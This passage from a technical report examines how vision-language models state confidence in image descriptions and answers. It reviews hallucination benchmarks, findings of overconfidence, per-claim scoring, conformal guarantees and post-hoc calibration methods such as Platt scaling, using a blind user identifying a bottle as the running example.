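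None of these benchmarks directly tests for object hallucination. The best-known benchmark that does is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) notes that some of the absent objects are chosen adversarially, meaning they often appear with the objects in the photo. For example, a fork is a good adversarial choice for a photo of a plate of food without one, because a model that relies on its language prior will tend to answer yes. According to *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Li and colleagues found that even the best VLMs of the time often reported absent objects.

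AMBER, another benchmark from 2023, comes closer to testing captioning. In one part, the model describes an image freely, and a program compares the objects the model names with a list people made for that image. In the other part, the model answers yes/no questions about objects, their attributes (such as color or number) and the relations between them. A caption can get all its objects right and still get their attributes or relations wrong.

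Neither benchmark's standard version includes a request for confidence. Researchers can easily add one to POPE because each question contains a single claim. Some researchers who train models to state their confidence more accurately have done so.

Models in 2026 still report things that are absent. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), Luo, Guo and colleagues edited 452 real photos to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. They asked nine VLMs whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. People gave the correct answer, "not visible", 98% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 70% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol 47%. On the unedited photos, all nine models were right at least 94% of the time, so they could recognize the parts.

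Luo and colleagues did not ask for a confidence figure, but the models could signal some doubt by answering "hard to see" instead of "clearly visible". All nine models chose "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see" when they wrongly reported a part as present. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly answered "clearly visible" for 24% of edited photos and "hard to see" for 22%. For MiMo v2.6 Pro, the figures were 57% and 3%.

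### Stated confidence in newer models

Developers have since replaced the models that Xuan and colleagues tested. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested several successors by asking for the exact name of what an image shows. For an image of a Bichon Frise, "dog" counts as wrong. The researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100.

Zhou and colleagues at Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, found that all five models in their calibration test were severely overconfident. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.379, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.423 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.440. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B had an ECE of 0.690, and its reasoning version had 0.648. Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence for more than 85% of its answers, though fewer than half of its answers on the benchmark were right. GPT-5.1 was about half as accurate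 as Gemini 3 Pro but had a slightly lower ECE because it stated low confidence more often.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how steeply accuracy rises with stated confidence, where a slope of 1 is ideal. The slope was 0.55 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.25 for Qwen3-VL-235B, so when Qwen's stated confidence rose by 20 points, its accuracy rose by about 5.

Other tests from 2026 also found overconfidence. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) had eight VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pick out a described picture from a grid of similar ones, such as a dozen baskets. The models' stated confidence was often higher than their accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that every open model tested on medical images was overconfident, and that larger models were no less so.

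Models are not always overconfident, at least in tests without images. In the text-only test *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In another test without images, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%. In the easier of two conditions, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5% and were right 83% of the time.

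### Being right once and being right every time

As models become more accurate, high confidence is justified more often. The best models of late 2026 rarely fail on simple questions, but their remaining failures are concentrated in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. More than half include an image. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

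The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and Claude Fable 5.2's score fell from 93% to 74%. Some drop is unavoidable because one error in 16 answers fails the whole family, but a person who uses a captioner many times a day needs it to be right repeatedly.

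Asking again does not always reveal a mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, had a 97.8% chance of being right on one try and a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four tries. Nearly all of its mistakes were therefore on questions it got wrong every time, so a user who asked again would usually have gotten another wrong answer. Repetition would have helped more with the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for which the figures were 69% and 84%.

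Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Another model classified the wrong answers to produce these shares, but a second judge model gave a similar visual share of 72%. Longer reasoning helped little with such errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for whole families by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and by 3 points on vision tasks.

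Kelly and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, but they did look for hedges in the wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The second judge found fewer hedges, but the order of the three companies was the same. Kelly and colleagues did not label hedges in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may simply hedge more often, whether or not they are right.

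High accuracy also makes a low ECE easy to reach, since a model that is right 98% of the time can do so by stating "98%" every time. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro raised this problem in 2024. GPT-4 had done better than other models on text questions, but they could not tell whether it was better calibrated or just more accurate.

### How the choice of questions and prompt affects the score

A benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions can change ECE even when the model behaves identically. Suppose a model states 95% for every answer and is right on 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones (invented figures):

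| Share of easy questions | Overall accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.40 |

Benchmark designers often remove easy questions because they do not separate strong models from weak ones. Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that all five of their screening models got right, and thinned out the remaining easy ones. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Wang and Rambow found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell almost consistently as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.96), so they considered it of little use as a separate measure. Everyday photos probably contain more easy objects, so a model's ECE on them could be much lower than on *WorldVQA*. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty, ECE figures from different benchmarks do not give a fair ranking of models.

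A benchmark's mix of correct answers also affects its results. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) showed eight open VLMs slices of brain scans and asked whether each contained a tumor or gross abnormality. One model, Gemma-4-12B, stated an average confidence of about 97% when it answered yes and about 90% when it answered no, with little difference between right and wrong answers.

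Such a number can look informative or misleading depending on who is in the scanner. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues explain this by splitting the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive when right answers tend to get higher confidence:

Cov(confidence, correctness) = q(1 − q) × (C_yes − C_no) × (A_yes − A_no) + covariance within each answer

Here q is the share of yes answers, C is the average confidence for each answer, and A is the share of those answers that are right. For Gemma, the last term is close to zero and C_yes is higher than C_no. Among healthy volunteers, every yes is wrong and every no is right, so A_yes − A_no is −1 and the covariance is negative. Among patients treated for brain tumors, about 83% of Gemma's yes answers and 44% of its no answers are right, so the covariance is positive. Similarly, on POPE, a model that states higher confidence for "yes"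 could look better if most of the objects were present and worse if most were absent.

For the tumor patients, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also tried every possible confidence cut-off. For all eight models, more than 5% of the answers above any cut-off were wrong. All eight were poor at the task, so the result may not hold for models that read scans well.

The wording and order of the request also affect measured calibration. Xuan and colleagues tried several prompts with Qwen2.5-VL 72B on the image version of IsoBench. ECE was 0.431 when the model gave its answer and confidence together, 0.402 when a second message asked for the confidence, and 0.447 when the model listed several candidate answers with a confidence for each. A two-stage prompt that began with a description of the image lowered it to 0.365. These differences are smaller than the gap between o3 and the instruction-tuned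 models, but large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. A fair comparison requires giving every model the same prompt, though that prompt may still suit some models better than others.

Most of the benchmark questions ask for a short answer or a choice from a list. Answer options rule out many of the errors a free description allows. For example, a model choosing between shampoo and conditioner can't answer "strawberries". A benchmark question also determines which claim the model has to make, whereas a captioner can leave out a label it can't read or add details nobody asked about. A model's calibration in captions may therefore be better or worse than its ECE on any of these benchmarks suggests.

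## Confidence in each claim of a long caption

One confidence figure is enough for a benchmark question with one answer, but a caption can contain many claims. Suppose a captioner describes the bottle of bathroom cleaner as "A white bottle with a blue cap on a wooden counter. It contains shampoo." The caption contains five claims: there is a bottle, it is white, its cap is blue, it stands on a wooden counter, and it contains shampoo. The captioner adds, "I am 80% sure." Four of the five claims are true, so the figure matches the share of true claims, but it is little help to a blind man who is about to wash his hair, because he can't tell that the claim about shampoo is false.

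### Five claims at 90% each

A single figure is also ambiguous. If each of the five claims has a 90% chance of being true, "90%" is the right figure for any one claim, but the chance that the whole caption is free of errors is lower. For independent claims it is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

With 20 such claims, the chance falls to 12%.

Claims in a caption are not independent, though. One blur or misread label can make several of them wrong at once, so they tend to be true or false together, which raises the chance that all five are true. If they were always all true or all false, that chance would be 90%. If no caption ever contained more than one error, each claim would be wrong in a different 10% of captions, leaving 50% with no errors. So when each of the five claims has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

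An accurate confidence figure for a whole caption would often be too low to be useful. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 everyday photos in detail. According to labels from GPT-4o, 87.8% of the descriptions contained at least one error. A captioner with that error rate could accurately state 12% confidence in every caption, but users would learn only that some detail is probably wrong.

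### Where in a caption the errors fall

Errors are not spread evenly through a caption. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, compared long descriptions from six captioners with detailed human descriptions of the same 198 photos. One language model split each human description into claims. Another checked whether the captioner's text supported, contradicted or omitted each claim, and quoted the relevant passage. Each sentence in the captioner's text then fell into one of three classes:

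- Supported: it agrees with at least one claim in the human description.
- Hallucinated: it contradicts at least one claim and agrees with none.
- Generic: it does neither.

These classes depend on the human description, not directly on the photo. A correct sentence about a hazard symbol counts as generic if the human writer left the symbol out, which puts it in the same class as filler such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". A mistake in the human description can make a true sentence count as hallucinated.

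On average, hallucinated sentences made up about 37% of the first quarter of a caption, 47% of the middle half and 39% of the last quarter, with sentences about fine detail given extra weight. Hu and colleagues suggest that captions start with large, obvious things and then move on to small objects, attributes and relations, which are harder to get right. Captions also became vaguer towards the end, with generic sentences rising from 10% of the first quarter to 28% of the last. The increase was 13 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human descriptions showed neither pattern, but this is weak evidence because the check compared each description with claims taken from its own text.

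Vague closing sentences can inflate any average confidence score. A sentence about a calm atmosphere is hard to get wrong, so a captioner that adds three of them can raise its average without getting any better at reading a label in the image.

Training can shift these patterns. Hu and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for correct detail in the middle of a caption and penalized vague endings. This reduced the gap in error rate between the middle and the opening from 9.6 to 3.6 percentage points. When they instead gave increasing weight to later sentences, the endings became less vague but contained more errors (29% compared with 24%).

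### Scores from word probabilities

An early method scored part of a caption using the probabilities that the captioning model gave to its words. Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues tried this with the captioning model OFA in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*. They scored a whole caption by the average or the lowest of its token probabilities, and a single claim by using only the tokens of the relevant word, such as a verb or an object.

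The average token probability can hide a doubtful word. If "shampoo" has a probability of 0.62 and the other 99 tokens in a caption have 0.98 each, the average is 0.976. The lowest probability, 0.62, reveals the doubtful word, but the lowest probability also tends to fall as captions get longer. A word can also have a low probability just because another word would fit equally well, such as "container" instead of "bottle".

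Petryk and colleagues tested the average on pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as a mug in grass and grass in a mug. The average matched both captions to the right pictures in 27% of pairs, close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below the 88.5% that people achieved. A standard image-text matching score reached 10%.

Scores for single words were more useful. The captioner produced 25 candidate captions for each photo, and the software checked the confidence of every common object they named. It rejected any caption in which an object's confidence fell below a threshold and tried the next most probable one. If all 25 failed, it kept the original. The best version used a small extra network, trained to predict whether a word would match human captions. It cut hallucinated objects by 30% on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos, from 2.0% to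 1.4% of all objects named. Sometimes it chose a more general word, such as "fruit" instead of "apples". In a separate comparison, plain word probabilities did nearly as well as the trained network.

That is good evidence that word probabilities can help choose between captions. But Petryk and colleagues note that they did not calibrate the probabilities, so words given a probability of 0.62 may not be correct 62% of the time.

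Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues tested calibration in *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (2023). They built a captioner for an assisted-living application with the Royal National Institute of Blind People. To prepare it for poor photos, they added blur, cropping, rotation and other faults to copies of pictures taken by blind people, then trained the model to make the same predictions for both versions. They then compared its confidence in its words with how well those words matched human captions.

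On the hardest photos, those that at most two of five human annotators could describe, its ECE was 44% lower than the original model's. On easier photos, the two models' ECE differed little. Its captions for the hardest photos were hardly any better, so the improvement came mainly from more appropriate confidence. Accuracy was measured by word matching, so some correct synonyms counted as errors.

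Their examples also show how such scores can mislead. The original model captioned a bottle of pills as "a bottle of seasoning" with 62% confidence, while the new one correctly captioned it as a bottle of pills with 35% confidence. Someone who heard both captions and trusted the higher score would choose the wrong one. Both models described dishwashing liquid as a drink, the original with 48% confidence and the new one with 31%. The lower score protects users only if the application withholds low-confidence captions or warns about them.

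### Asking the model about its own claims

Word probabilities mix doubt about what is in the photo with doubt about how to phrase it. A yes/no question about a claim removes much of the second kind. Atabuzzaman and colleagues show the VLM the photo again, ask whether one claim from its own caption is true, and compute:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

They found that this score separates true claims from false ones better than average word probability or a separate image-text matching model does.

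Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, ask each question in several ways. Their method, TACO, has four steps after the VLM has written a description:

1. A language model turns the description into yes/no questions, each about one object, attribute or relation, such as "Is there a truck?" It avoids negative questions because the VLMs often misread them.
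2. The language model rewords each question several times. VLMs are sensitive to wording, so this reveals more doubt than repeating the same question.
3. The VLM looks at the image and answers every version. The majority answer wins, and the software computes a confidence for it.
4. The language model rewrites the description to fit the winning answers, without seeing the image.

There are two ways to compute the confidence in step 3. One is agreement, the share of answers that match the majority. The other also uses the probability that the VLM gave to each matching answer:

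agreement = matching answers ÷ all answers

weighted confidence = sum of the matching answers' probabilities ÷ number of all answers

Suppose the VLM answers yes to four of five versions of "Is this a bottle of shampoo?", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and no to the fifth. Agreement is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and weighted confidence is 3.0 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Agreement depends only on the answers, so it also works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

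On the image-description part of the AMBER benchmark, TACO with agreement removed many errors and few correct objects:

| Model | Hallucinated objects | Descriptions with a hallucination | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.7% → 6.5% | 49.5% → 29.1% | 51.1% → 48.5% |
| CogVLM2 | 11.3% → 7.6% | 50.9% → 36.6% | 61.9% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.7% → 5.3% | 34.8% → 28.4% | 63.3% → 61.9% |

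Weighted confidence gave almost the same results here. It did somewhat better than agreement on POPE's yes/no questions, where it raised LLaVA's accuracy on adversarial questions from 79.6% to 84.9%. CogVLM2's accuracy rose by less than one point on those questions and fell by about one point on the version with randomly chosen absent objects. Leaving out the rewording lowered POPE scores by 0.3 to 3.2 points. Liu and colleagues did not test how rewording affects descriptions.

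They say that TACO improves calibration, but these results measure accuracy. The POPE results are more direct evidence, because answers varied more across wordings when the majority answer was wrong. Agreement can therefore help identify errors, but claims with 80% agreement aren't necessarily true 80% of the time. TACO also shows users only the rewritten description, not the confidence.

Checking whether a model's answers agree can't reveal an error that it makes every time, and nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes in the test by Kelly and colleagues were of this kind. Rewording a question may expose some of these errors by changing the answer, but a strong language prior can produce the same "yes" for every wording. Researchers have also tried showing users where different models disagree, and training a model to label its own sentences with confidence levels.

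Another drawback is the number of extra model calls. A description with ten claims and five wordings of each needs 50 extra VLM answers and 12 calls to the language model. These can run in parallel, but a phone user would probably notice the delay or the bill.

### Marking the doubtful words

Another approach is to leave the text as it is and mark the parts that are probably wrong. SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition, tested systems that do this in English, French, Italian and Chinese. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams took part. The texts came from the 20,000 annotated answers about images that Mickus and colleagues had collected, so most were replies to questions, many of which were designed to provoke errors. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that 74.7% of the English training texts contain at least one marked error.

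A system had to give the probability that each character in a text belonged to an error and name the type of error: invention, wrong description of something visible, misread text, miscounting or other. The target probability was the share of annotators who had marked that character. If two of three annotators marked "mathematical symbols", the target for those characters was 0.67.

The best average scores across the four languages were 0.58 for the correlation between predicted and target probabilities, 0.46 when the type of error also had to match, and 0.51 for overlap between the marked passages, where 1 is perfect. Small differences between teams mean little, because the top English team's rank ranged from 1st to 10th when the organizers resampled the test texts.

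A high correlation here does not show good calibration, because the competition used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the probabilities. A system that gave 0.01 to text nobody marked, 0.02 to text one annotator marked and 0.03 to text everyone marked would get a perfect score, although a user would take 3% to mean the text was almost certainly fine. The target also measures how many people noticed a problem, which can differ from the chance that the text is wrong.

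The scores include credit for leaving error-free texts unmarked, so a baseline that never marks anything scored 0.155 in English. The competing systems also marked too little, so a blind user could not safely treat an unmarked caption as correct. They found no errors in 31% to 46% of the texts, depending on the language, while annotators found none in 16% to 26%.

Abebe and Moslem (2026), in *SpanCalib-VLM*, describe one entry in detail. It combines two models. The first is a tagger, which estimates an error probability for each token after training on the annotators' agreement. The second is a fine-tuned Qwen VLM, which lists the passages it finds doubtful. The final score for each character is:

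score = 0.55 × tagger probability + 0.45 × (1 if the VLM marked it, otherwise 0)

A character scores 0.505 if the tagger gives it a probability of 0.1 and the VLM marks it, but 0.44 if the tagger gives it 0.8 and the VLM doesn't mark it. Abebe and Moslem chose the weights based on results on validation data, so these scores are hard to interpret as chances of error.

On the English validation texts, the combination had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the tagger and 0.29 for the VLM. On the official test, its correlation fell to 0.32 and its overlap from 0.39 to 0.25. Some drop was likely, because the team had tuned the system on the validation texts and the test included human-written errors that were absent from training. The validation overlap of 0.39 also overstates performance on texts with errors, where it was only 0.20, compared with 0.91 on texts without errors.

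The tagger hardly used the image. A version given only the text had almost the same correlation (0.368 against 0.369). The tagger had apparently learned which phrases tend to be wrong, whatever the image shows. Abebe and Moslem report that it sometimes flags rare but correct visual details. It might, for example, flag an unusual product name on a label. The system also misses errors near the end of long texts, because the tagger processes at most 512 tokens.

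### Removing claims with a statistical guarantee

Software needs a threshold to flag or remove claims using any of these scores. Conformal methods use examples with known errors to choose a threshold that limits how often the result is wrong.

Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, apply this to CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption matches an image. They repeatedly hide some of the caption's words and parts of the image. If the match improves when a word is hidden, that word is suspect. They then choose the threshold as follows:

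1. For each possible threshold, measure the average rate of false alarms on captions with known errors.
2. Add a safety margin, since those captions are only a sample.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the rate plus the margin stays within the tolerance, there and at every higher threshold.

The guarantee has the form:

P(R < α) ≥ 1 − δ

R is the average false-alarm rate over all captions of the same kind, α is the tolerance, and δ is the accepted chance that the sample was misleading. The guarantee assumes that new captions and images resemble the sample.

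Some captions in the test set had one noun swapped, such as "cat" for "dog". With a false-alarm tolerance of 20%, about 20% of the method's flags were false alarms, but it found the wrong word in only 40% of the captions that had one. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and missed errors are usually worse for a blind user.

The guarantee also weakens when the data change. On another test set, the method wrongly flagged 31.4% of correct words, above the 30% tolerance. Gomes and colleagues point to differences between the calibration and test captions, and warn that a threshold set on short captions can be too lenient for long ones.

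Other work removes doubtful claims from the caption. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes how Mohri and Hashimoto did this for text-only models in 2024. Li and colleagues extended the method to image descriptions. For each of 400 calibration photos, they find the lowest confidence threshold that removes every false claim. To make 90% of new descriptions error-free, they use the 361st lowest of these thresholds. On 100 other photos, over 50 random splits, the share of error-free descriptions matched the target. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with an error fell from 87.8% to about 10%.

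This guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless. With a random score, the threshold would rise until almost nothing was left, and an empty description counts as free of errors. A better score keeps more true claims but doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Li and colleagues had to remove far fewer claims from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions than from weaker models' descriptions.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues use their yes/no score to limit the average share of false claims among those that remain. Their safety margin for 400 calibration photos and a δ of 10% is:

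√(ln(1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (2 × 400)) ≈ 0.054

To meet a 10% limit, the observed share of false claims therefore has to be below 4.6%. They also try up to 20,000 thresholds, any of which might look good by chance, and allowing for this raises the limit to 17%. This guarantees that at least 83% of the remaining claims are true on average, so a five-claim caption could often still contain an error. Claims also count as true based on the judge model's labels, which are sometimes wrong.

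Filtering leaves a list of claims, which software usually has to turn back into readable text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that a language model used for this can add new false claims. TACO's last step has the same risk.

### Why the guarantee does not cover one photograph

All of these guarantees are averages over many photos. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses the statistical term "marginal" for this. Suppose a captioner filters its descriptions so that 10% contain an error (invented figures):

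| Photos | Number | Descriptions with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Blurred | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The captioner meets its 10% target, yet most descriptions of blurred photos are wrong. A blind user who can't tell that a photo is blurred would hear "90% guaranteed" and be misled. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that, for text models, some inputs are much riskier than others and most methods reduce errors only on average.

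If the calibration photos are mostly clear and the user's are mostly blurred, even the average no longer holds. The COCO photos that Li and colleagues used are a poor match for pictures taken by people who can't see what is in the frame.

A developer could set a separate threshold for blurred photos, but would need many labeled examples. With only 100, the safety margin that Atabuzzaman and colleagues use grows to 10.7 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 10% limit, even one that removed every false claim. With enough examples, the guarantee would cover blurred photos on average, but the man with the bottle would still not know the chance of error for his particular photo.

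## Correcting confidence without retraining the model

A developer can often make stated confidence more accurate without changing the captioning model. The developer can reword the request for confidence or use software to adjust the number before the user hears it. Researchers call this adjustment post-hoc calibration. Most tests of both methods use questions about images, not captions.

### Asking for confidence differently

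A plain request for an answer and a confidence does not mention that the answer could be something else. Three kinds of prompt try to bring doubt into the text before the model writes its final number:

- **Several candidates (Top-K).** The model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, and the software takes the most probable one. If the model has to divide 100% among shampoo, conditioner and cleaner, 95% for shampoo leaves little for the others.
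- **Self-reflection.** The model answers, and a second message asks how likely that answer is to be correct.
- **The two-stage visual prompt.** The first message asks only for a detailed description of the image and a confidence in what is seen. The second asks the actual question, along with a confidence that takes the first one into account. If the model has already written that it can barely read a label, those words are part of its input when it states its final confidence.

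Xuan and colleagues designed the two-stage visual prompt and compared it with the other prompts on the image version of IsoBench, using two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. In the baseline, the model reasoned step by step and gave its answer and confidence in one reply.

| Prompt | 7B: right | 7B: ECE | 72B: right | 72B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 47.7% | 0.467 | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Several candidates | 49.6% | 0.462 | 51.1% | 0.447 |
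| Self-reflection | 47.7% | 0.436 | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| Two-stage visual prompt | 49.2% | 0.424 | 57.0% | 0.365 |

The visual prompt had the lowest ECE for both models, but only part of the improvement came from lower confidence. With this prompt, the 72B model's average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, fell from about 97% to 93.5%, while its accuracy rose by 3 points to 57%, which left it still badly overconfident. Self-reflection lowered average confidence slightly more, to about 92.5%, so the visual prompt had the lower ECE of the two because it produced more correct answers.

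A larger comparison found no prompt that helped consistently. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Park and colleagues tested eight open VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They used 2,012 questions about 799 medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, from three public collections. A third of the questions had yes/no answers and the rest were open-ended.

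Prompting for three candidate answers cut InternVL3-8B's ECE on open-ended questions from 0.353 to 0.140, but raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.363 to 0.420. Another prompt warned the model that it would be punished for a wrong answer given with high confidence. It slightly raised ECE on open-ended questions for all eight models.

Asking for the confidence in a separate message, which had helped slightly on IsoBench, appeared to make calibration much worse here. InternVL3-8B's ECE on open-ended questions reached 0.906. Because the model states high confidence, an ECE that high means almost every answer was marked wrong, although the same model got 54% right with a different prompt. The first of the two messages did not specify a format, so the model may have written long replies that the judge rejected. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effect of self-reflection.

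### Platt scaling

Post-hoc calibration uses a record of how often the captioner was right in the past. The developer collects claims with their stated confidence, has someone mark each one true or false, and fits a formula that turns the stated number into a more accurate one. In Platt scaling, the formula is:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here p is the stated confidence, and logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) converts it to log-odds, which are 0 for 50% and 2.94 for 95%. σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts log-odds back to a probability. The developer chooses a and b to make the corrected confidences fit the true and false labels as well as possible.

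Suppose a developer labels 400 claims from different photos (invented figures). The captioner stated 95% for 200 of them, of which 140 were true, and 80% for the other 200, of which 100 were true. The best fit is a = 0.544 and b = −0.754. For a stated 95%:

0.544 × 2.94 − 0.754 ≈ 0.85, and σ(0.85) ≈ 0.70

The user now hears "70%", the share of such claims that were true. A stated 80% becomes 50%, and a stated 90%, which never occurred in the sample, becomes 61%. With only two stated values, the formula can match both observed rates exactly, so ECE on these 400 claims falls from 0.275 to 0. With more values, it can only approximate the rates. The developer therefore needs to test the formula on claims that were not used to fit it.

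Shen (2026) reports a case from a text-only test in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. The correction for Qwen2.5-14B lowered a stated confidence of 100% to 94% and a stated confidence of 90% to about 70%. One of the answers lowered to about 70% was a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence.

Several other methods also correct stated confidence. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one positive number, T, and has no b. It can't move a stated confidence from above 50% to below 50%, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive number leaves them positive. This limit matters when a model is usually wrong. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of Shen's multiple-choice science questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Isotonic regression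 fits a step function that never decreases as stated confidence rises. Histogram binning groups answers by stated confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group.

All these methods need a numeric confidence to correct, and a model may not give one. Ferdous also tried a second small VLM, SmolVLM, which gave a readable confidence in only one of five pilot attempts with the best of three prompts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a workaround for text models that express confidence through hedges instead of numbers. The software estimates the confidence that the original wording conveys, corrects that estimate with Platt scaling, looks up hedges that match the corrected value, and has the answer rewritten with them.

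### Results on medical images

Byun and colleagues fitted each correction on four-fifths of the medical questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that every question was tested once. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average ECE of stated confidence was:

| Method | Yes/no questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no correction | 0.243 | 0.419 |
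| Three candidates, no correction | 0.289 | 0.356 |
| Platt scaling | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.029 | 0.035 |

Post-hoc calibration clearly beat prompting. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* also reports a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. By that measure, the error remaining after calibration looks larger, at about 0.10, but much of it may be due to chance. With ten groups per test fold, even perfect calibration would give an average ECE of about 0.08 or 0.09.

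A bigger concern is that post-hoc calibration matches confidence to the labels even where the labels are wrong. A small language model judged whether the open-ended answers were correct, and on a sample weighted towards disputed cases it accepted only 75% of the answers that a human expert accepted. If it also rejected too many correct answers on the other questions, the models looked more overconfident than they were, and the corrections lowered their confidence too far.

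### Why the order of claims stays the same

A strictly increasing correction always turns a higher number into a higher number. If one claim has more confidence than another before the correction, it still has more afterwards, and if two claims are tied, they stay tied:

p₁ > p₂ if and only if g(p₁) > g(p₂)

AUROC depends only on these comparisons between true and false claims, so it cannot change, while ECE can change because it depends on the confidence values themselves. In the example with 400 claims, AUROC stays at 0.60 after the correction. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever a is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task that Shen tested. Isotonic regression can merge different confidence levels, which may change AUROC slightly. On average, it reduced about 20 levels to 5.

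The correction therefore doesn't make a captioner's errors easier for users to find, though the man with the bottle may decide to ask someone if he hears 70% instead of 95%.

Shen's results show how limiting this can be. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely better than guessing. Shen also looked for confidence thresholds above which no more than 20% of answers would be wrong, with a statistical safety margin. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%, partly because each calibration set had only 200 questions.

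### Adding a hallucination detector

To change the order, a correction needs information that is not in the stated number. Byun and colleagues took theirs from a hallucination detector called VASE. The VLM answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy. The software groups answers with the same meaning, compares the two sets, and computes a score that tends to be higher when the answer has little basis in the image. Platt scaling then takes two inputs:

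corrected confidence = σ(a × c + b × h + d)

Here c is the stated confidence, this time used directly rather than as log-odds, and h is the detector's score. In every fit, a higher detector score lowered the corrected confidence or left it unchanged.

For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, the average fitted values were a = 12.9, b = −0.79 and d = −11.3. With these values, a stated 95% becomes 72% if the detector's score is 0 and 54% if it is 1, while a stated 90% with a score of 0 becomes 58%. An answer with a stated 90% can therefore rank above one with a stated 95%, which ordinary Platt scaling does not allow.

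*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* calls this hallucination-aware calibration. It changed the AUROC of stated confidence as follows:

| Model | Yes/no: Platt only | Yes/no: with detector | Open-ended: Platt only | Open-ended: with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
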